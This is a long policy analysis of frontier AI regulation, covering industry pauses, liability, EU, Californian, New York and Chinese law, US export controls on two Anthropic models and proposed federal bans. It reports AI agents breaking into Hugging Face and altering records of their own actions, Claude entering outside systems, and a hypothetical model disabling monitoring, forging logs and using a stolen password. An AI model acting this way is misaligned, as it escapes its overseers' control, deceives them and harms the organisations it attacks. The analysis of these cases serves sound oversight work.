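Most of the pauses, however, came after a model had already escaped its limits. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An incident can persuade a company that its own expected loss is larger than it thought, and the company then waits, as in the example above. But if the first serious accident is irreversible, the company will learn this too late to prevent the damage.

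The completed pauses also lasted only weeks, whereas Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call in September but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

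Anthropic has provided the best example of a developer showing restraint without an accident. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. The company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far, according to *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (Punto Informatico, 2026), so it has many to fix in that time. The delay didn't obviously bother investors. Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced it, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), although a single day's trading proves little. The same article reports that Anthropic had released two new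 frontier models earlier that month.

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to make future models more capable. For a law that would bind every company, Amodei suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He may have other reasons for starting with a short wait, but the difference is what we would expect from the competition argument, since a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too.

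### Why companies ask for rules

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could pursue an attack nobody had ordered. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

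He wanted companies to start setting standards while legislators worked, because laws take time. But he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so even companies that all want to slow down may need the state's permission.

In November he went further and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single defecting company could endanger the public. He now wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training. On September 9, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

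A company in the race described above would have good reason to ask for such rules, because it does better when everyone waits than when everyone releases. It could also be hoping for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The Pentagon's Emil Michael suspects that talk of danger will lead to decisions that favor established companies.

Lobbying is better evidence than an essay of what a company wants. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. He says the draft would have overridden some US state laws and barred the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He proposes that someone write the strict bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities,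 and the next Congress may test whether he keeps that promise.

### Liability and insurance

Liability avoids many of the problems of writing red lines. Legislators don't have to define self-replication or predict which ability will be dangerous. They leave the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its systems better than any official, and make it pay for the harm if the precautions fail. Liability also covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet, costs a careful company little, and creates no licensing office for powerful companies to influence.

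Liability insurance can encourage safety before an accident happens. An insurer that might have to pay for a break-in has reason to inspect the developer's security and charge more for sloppy tests. If the law makes insurance compulsory, victims can also collect from the insurer when the developer has gone bankrupt.

Liability and insurance work best for harms that somebody can afford. A trillion-dollar company might be able to pay for even the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in Amodei's scenario, but it could not pay for $10 trillion in damage, and insurers have limits too. In 1957 the US Congress capped the liability of nuclear operators, partly because private insurers would not fully cover the worst possible accident.

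The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a solution to this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages for a small accident if the developer had also risked a much larger, uninsurable one. Suppose careless testing leads to a hundred minor break-ins for every $10 trillion catastrophe. Adding $100 billion to the damages for each break-in would make developers face the full expected cost.

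The proposal would deter developers by making near misses very expensive, which is necessary if the disaster itself can't be punished. But a judge would have to estimate how often minor break-ins turn into catastrophes before any catastrophe has happened. Experts' estimates differ enormously, and a court is no better placed to settle the question than a regulator. The scheme also fails if no near miss comes before the catastrophe.

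Liability also needs political support. Kraus notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in the first half of 2025. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that safety legislation should leave existing liability intact and that complying with the legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits. But Amodei rejects the view that liability alone would be enough.

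Michael would rely on the laws that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission already enforce, according to BOL News. Asked about the Hugging Face break-in, he said he didn't know what kind of regulation would have stopped it. His point is fair, because the best-fitting rule, a ban on unmonitored hacking tests, is obvious mainly in hindsight. But enforcement after the fact requires someone to identify the culprit, and Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

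### Resilience instead of prohibition

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. A new ability in the laboratory takes time to transform a hospital or a bank, because people have to redesign their work around it and existing safety rules slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to notice problems and correct them, and they reject the view of AI on which most proposed bans depend.

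They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable model can do little without money, access and permission, and people can withhold all of these. Control therefore doesn't depend only on developers giving the model the right goals, because operators can also limit its access, monitor it and audit its work, as they already do with other software and with employees.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Governments would fund better cyberdefense, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. These measures help whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because the falling cost of building a given capability makes such restrictions ever harder to enforce. They also think concentration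 would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems.

The events of 2026 support parts of both views. Hugging Face showed resilience by detecting its intruder with AI-assisted monitoring and repairing the damage. But the agents had escaped from a developer's own tests and stolen the credentials they needed. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks gives no protection against agents that get in without anyone granting them access.

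A government could improve its defenses and also forbid a few especially dangerous steps. The two policies conflict mainly where a ban would keep useful models from defenders.

### Facts and the burden of proof

More evidence could help resolve several of these disagreements. Researchers could test the competition premise directly by measuring how much business a company loses when it pauses. Insurers' prices could reveal whether they can assess the risk. A longer record of incidents would show whether small failures usually give warning of larger ones, and whether defenders are keeping up with attackers.

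Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). He still rejects a pause, because he believes that careful developers can lower that risk and that authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first. Stuart Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette and wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it. Michael and other opponents of advance rules want evidence of harm before the state interferes.

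Irreversibility is the best reason to put the burden of proof on developers. If a government wrongly forbids a training run, it can lift the ban next year, but it can't undo a permanent loss of control. But delay does irreversible harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The amount of proof a government needs should depend on what it wants to forbid. If the fears prove wrong, a two-month wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successor would do far less harm than a permanent ban on superintelligence, so a legislature can justify the wait on weaker evidence.

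## What does existing law already forbid or require?

The main frontier AI laws mostly require developers to look for dangers, write down how they will handle them, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. None of them bans superintelligence or makes a developer wait before using a new model to build the next one. The European Union has the strictest law. California and New York have passed similar statutes, though bills in Congress might override them, and Illinois lawmakers have taken up the subject in SB 315. China regulates AI services offered to the public but has no separate statute for frontier models.

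| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Regulator | Highest fine | In force | Does it forbid dangerous models outright? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the weights | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 | No, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
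| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 | No, but a large developer may not operate without a disclosure statement |
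| China, Interim Measures for generative AI | Providers of services to the public in mainland China, whatever their compute or revenue | Control content and training data; pass a security assessment and register if the service can sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Set by other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law | August 15, 2023 | No, but some services may not launch without registration |

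These duties concern disclosure and risk management. None of the four laws sets a red line against self-replication, unauthorized hacking or a model that nobody can switch off. A few clauses can keep a model off the market, but they depend on an official's decision, the developer's own criteria or required documentation.

### The European Union

The AI Act reserves its strictest model rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." A model belongs to this class if it is about as capable as the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took twice that, so the EU threshold covers models well below the American one. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

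Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble lists loss of control and self-replication among the risks to consider. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model's escape may not count as one if it causes no such harm.

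A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, help in making weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control to include cases where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Each signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risk stays within that limit. If the risk exceeds the limit, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as needed. The promise applies both before and after release, and is the closest that any text in this section comes to a red line on loss of control.

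But each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

Under Articles 92 and 93, the Commission can also test a model itself, demand safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A Commission spokesman pointed to these powers in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it. A company with a turnover of €10 billion that defied an order could face a fine of €300 million.

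The Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. None of those bans depends on whether anyone can control the model.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The statute's findings name loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) shows. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

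- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's law uses the same definition. The definition determines what developers have to assess and report, but neither legislature made it a crime to create such a risk.

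A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it decides whether to release a model. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule.

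SB 53 also requires the developer to "comply with" its framework, which makes a company's promises there legally binding for as long as they stand. If the framework rules out releasing a model that has disabled its monitors, releasing one breaks the law. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not prevent a developer from withdrawing a pledge, and it was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. The duty to comply also does not require a company to withhold a model if the company never promised to do so.

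Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident," and both define the term narrowly. Loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialized also counts. Only one category covers incidents that have not yet caused harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

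The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' deception met the near-miss test. METR's finding that agents had altered records of their own actions supports the view that it did, but OpenAI could argue that the alterations were small and didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law, though the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals each year from January 2027.

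New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office can write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But California's law, unlike New York's, protects employees who report serious dangers.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This filing rule is the closest New York comes to a ban. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but no safety information. A developer that fails to file it must pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any share of the office's costs that it owes.

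The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It also treated a model acting without a user's request as a possible safety incident, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An amendment removed both provisions. It also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. A first violation now costs at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

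The removed ban also had a weakness, because it relied on the developer to decide that its model was too dangerous. Still, prosecutors could have used a company's internal emails to show that it knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Now they have to look for a false statement, a missing report or a company's failure to follow its framework.

Both US states' laws leave gaps. New York's main penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, so a start-up with a very powerful model and few customers must report incidents but doesn't face those penalties for failing to. Both laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, so they would do little to restrain the federal government if it built its own frontier models.

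### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can therefore keep a chatbot from launching, which no official in California or New York can do under the laws above.

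The assessment, however, mostly covers content, such as political material, discrimination and privacy violations. It wasn't designed to test whether a model would copy itself or resist shutdown. Official Chinese guidance discusses loss of control, notably in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, but the framework is not binding. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring of AI risks but set no limit for frontier models.

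The Interim Measures therefore largely do not cover a Chinese laboratory that tests a dangerous model internally. But officials have considerable informal power over companies and could tell one to stop without citing an AI rule.

### A model misbehaves before release

A hypothetical developer is based in San Francisco and has an office in New York, customers in Europe and $10 billion in annual revenue. It has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and signed the EU Code. On Monday, March 1, 2027, three weeks before release, its engineers discover that the model switched off monitoring software during routine coding work, wrote false log entries to hide this, and used a stolen password to enter another part of the company's network, though nobody has been hurt.

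The company first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The loss-of-control category doesn't apply, because nobody was injured. The deception category may, because the model tampered with its monitoring outside any test of deception, but the company must also judge whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it concludes on March 1 that it does, these are its deadlines:

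- **March 2:** If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, under both US state laws.
- **March 4:** It must report to New York's new office.
- **March 16:** It must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's reporting period starts once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so managers can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. If the company decides in good faith that the risk hasn't materially increased, it owes neither US state an incident report. It would still have to include its assessment in the next confidential summary on internal use, and in the public report when it releases the model.

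In Europe, the company must take the episode into account when it assesses and reduces the model's risks. It may not have to report the episode as a serious incident, because no serious harm followed. If the model had copied its own weights out of the company, the Code would require a first report within five days. As a signatory, the company must also check whether the new evidence puts the risk of loss of control above the limit it chose, and hold the release if it does.

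If the company still wants to release the model on schedule, neither the California nor the New York statute lets an official stop it. If the release breaks the company's own framework, one violation in each of the two states would cost it at most $2 million in total, which is less than two hours of its revenue. The European Commission could restrict the release in the EU, but it would first have to learn of the problem and probably test the model. Chinese regulators could refuse to register the model if the company offered it to the public in China.

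If the company instead cancels the release and keeps using the model for research, the US state laws would require summaries of the risk but would not allow anyone to order the company to switch the model off. The EU's position is less clear, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption is now central to the Commission's first major case.

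### The first European cases

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One group of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

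As an early step, the Commission can demand documents that show how a developer complies, and it can fine a developer that supplies false or misleading information. If the answers aren't good enough, it can test the model.

The Commission soon asked about the summer's break-ins, including the attack on Hugging Face and hacking tests in which Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organizations. A testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left Claude with real internet access, and Claude got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

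The Commission received both companies' replies on November 24. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organizations and how the companies have changed their risk assessments. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission has fined neither company, and a spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

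Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The companies can argue that the agents were taking part in tests, which the Act exempts before a model goes on sale. The Commission can point to Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

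The Commission's argument is stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it was tested, and weakest for the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face. If the exemption covers that model, the EU's strictest AI rules will do little to constrain developers during the period when they know least about what they have built.

### How Washington stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

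The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but in June 2026 it took two leading models out of use in an evening. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to selected customers.

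#### The legal basis

The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

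The letter to Anthropic cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a section of the 2018 act on interim controls for emerging technology. But the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, and didn't explain what military intelligence use the models enabled. It covered people inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

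The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off all customers, including Americans, rather than try to sort them by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The legal question is whether a person who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology, but a customer of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules don't cover. The government's best reply is that a customer could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable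 form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. This suggests that access to a technology isn't a release just because someone could copy the technology with great effort.

Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but four House members from both parties questioned how Commerce had used it. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice procedure in the 2018 act, what evidence it had, and whether rival models had the same capability. A customer challenged the order in court on June 23.

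#### The reason and the end

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government appeared to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The company said the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex (2026).

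Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 went only to US organizations the government had approved.

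The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model quickly, which defenders of binding limits sometimes have to argue is possible. It also shows why many of them want a statute, since Commerce published no test that Fable 5 had failed and no standard for making it available again. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. The company may have had special reason to worry about fairness, because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk in February.

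Export control is also poorly suited to preventing loss of control. The order restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic's American staff free to run them and train their successors. An identical order to OpenAI would have kept foreign employees away from the research model that helped break into Hugging Face, but it would not have required the company to turn the model off.

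## What would a law with an outright ban look like, and who may pass it?

The export controls of June 2026 blocked access to two models but did not stop their developer from running them. Three bills in Congress would give the government more direct powers, but only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains an outright ban. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill on September 3, 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

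Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a particular model in an emergency, but it doesn't prohibit any type of model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would keep a model off the market until its developer takes part in federal testing.

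| Bill | What it forbids | Trigger | Who decides | How the ban ends | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Developing or deploying superintelligence; for a time, other advanced AI development | Ban: what the system can do. Pause: reportedly 10²⁵ operations | New cabinet-level agency | Pause: when the agency has rules and model reviews running. Ban: only if Congress repeals it | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
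| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Whatever an emergency order names | More than 10²⁶ operations and an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Within 45 days for a provisional order; after 90 days for a final one, unless renewed | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Deploying a model without taking part in federal evaluation | More than 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | When the developer complies | At least $1 million a day |

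A company that started a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations during the Sanders-Casar pause would break the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could go ahead but would have reporting duties and might face an emergency order. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let it train the model but not deploy it without joining the testing program.

### Could a developer know that it was breaking the ban?

According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause covers systems that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer can easily work out in advance whether a system will exceed this limit from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the limit in about 29 days. The limit is the same as the EU's threshold, so the pause would cover models much weaker than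 today's best.

The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, which is harder to predict. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways, and the bill would ban any system that meets either definition. The first covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

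The first definition doesn't say whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist in each field, or how many fields are enough. It also sets a lower threshold than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system only has to match people, not far exceed them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If the ban had been in force, a prosecutor could have used his statement as evidence that Astra was illegal.

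In public, the sponsors have described something narrower. Sanders wrote of a mind smarter than any human that could operate beyond our control. In a clip published as Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar spoke of AI that people can no longer control or turn off. The summary's first definition would ban a system that equals human experts at most tasks even if it stops when told to, but Casar's description would not cover that system. A specialized hacking program that nobody can switch off would fit his description but probably not the first definition.

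The law firm Crowell & Moring lists more specific criteria in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Developers can test for these abilities. But Amodei says AI has already begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents entered secured systems in July. If meeting one criterion is enough, the ban would cover models that already exist. If a system has to meet all of them, a model that breaks into computers and improves its successors would stay legal as long as it could be switched off.

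Before training starts, a developer can use smaller models to forecast the new model's general performance, but it can't reliably predict each new ability. The wording about easy modification adds to the uncertainty, since AISI found that better tools and instructions alone can raise a model's score. A frontier developer whose model was near the legal limit couldn't be confident that it was acting legally, though a company building a small translation model could.

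That is a serious problem for a law that carries 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids. Congress could limit the crime to developers who knew what they were building, but this would give companies a reason not to test.

It would be better if the agency published specific tests and checked each large model at set points during training. A developer whose model passed could continue without fear of prosecution, and one that continued after failing would commit a crime. The bill already provides for an agency that reviews models and monitors them at every stage, so this would not require a new design. The agency would still have to deal with models that hide what they can do.

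The sponsors' summary gives no deadline for ending the pause. A president could prolong it by delaying the agency's creation, or end it by rushing through weak rules. The "corporate death penalty," which usually means that the government dissolves a company, would also give the agency enormous power over firms that can't be sure what is prohibited.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, called the ban a profound mistake, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The strength of this objection depends on how the ban defines the systems it covers. A ban on systems that nobody can switch off would give up little useful medicine, but a ban on systems that match people in many fields could include those best suited to medical research.

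### Stopping one model at a time

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) builds on the California and New York laws and adds a yearly outside audit for large developers. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if it hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so people could dispute what counts.

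The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Developers in this group are those that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is the opposite of a red line, because a large enough benefit could justify a serious danger.

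Emergency orders use a different test. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines almost as the California and New York laws do. The process would work like this:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
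2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Until then, courts can hear only constitutional objections.

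A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, so a model could stay blocked for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. The order would also cover modified versions and later models that learned largely from the blocked one. The San Francisco developer in the earlier example has $10 billion in annual revenue, and a fine of $10 million a day would take more than a third of it. Under the two US states' laws, it risked about $2 million in total.

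If officials do nothing, the developer can carry on under the FRONTIER Act, but the pause continues under the Sanders-Casar bill. A legislature that expects regulators to be slow or reluctant should care about this difference more than about the size of the fines.

The FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent a repeat of June's improvised order against Anthropic. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited a rule on military intelligence, and an official could do the same again. Regulators could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so if better algorithms make it possible to train dangerous models with less compute, some would fall outside the law.

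The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is simpler. Developers would have to give the Energy Department whatever it requested, including code, training data and weights, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The wording on Congress.wiki bars anyone who doesn't comply from deploying a model. Developers can comply by taking part, even if their model doesn't pass, so a model with alarming results could apparently still go on sale. The restriction doesn't apply to training.

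Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. The prohibition would last until federal safeguards were in place, Crowell & Moring reports. Outside Congress, the group Irreplaceable has begun a campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development.

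### What a US state may do

A US state could pass its own ban unless federal law preempted it, meaning displaced it. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over US state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which forbids US states to go further, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. Even if a federal statute doesn't mention preemption, courts will set aside a US state law if it is impossible to obey both.

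The Constitution also limits US states when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Because it gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts don't let states discriminate against outside businesses or place clearly excessive burdens on trade between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere. So California could probably ban the sale of a dangerous model to its residents if it treated local and outside developers alike.

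A ban on training would be easier to avoid. California can regulate engineers and data centers within its borders, but has much less power over a Texas company that trains a model in Texas. This leaves a large gap in protection against loss of control, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Laws that require companies to publish safety information may also face free speech challenges.

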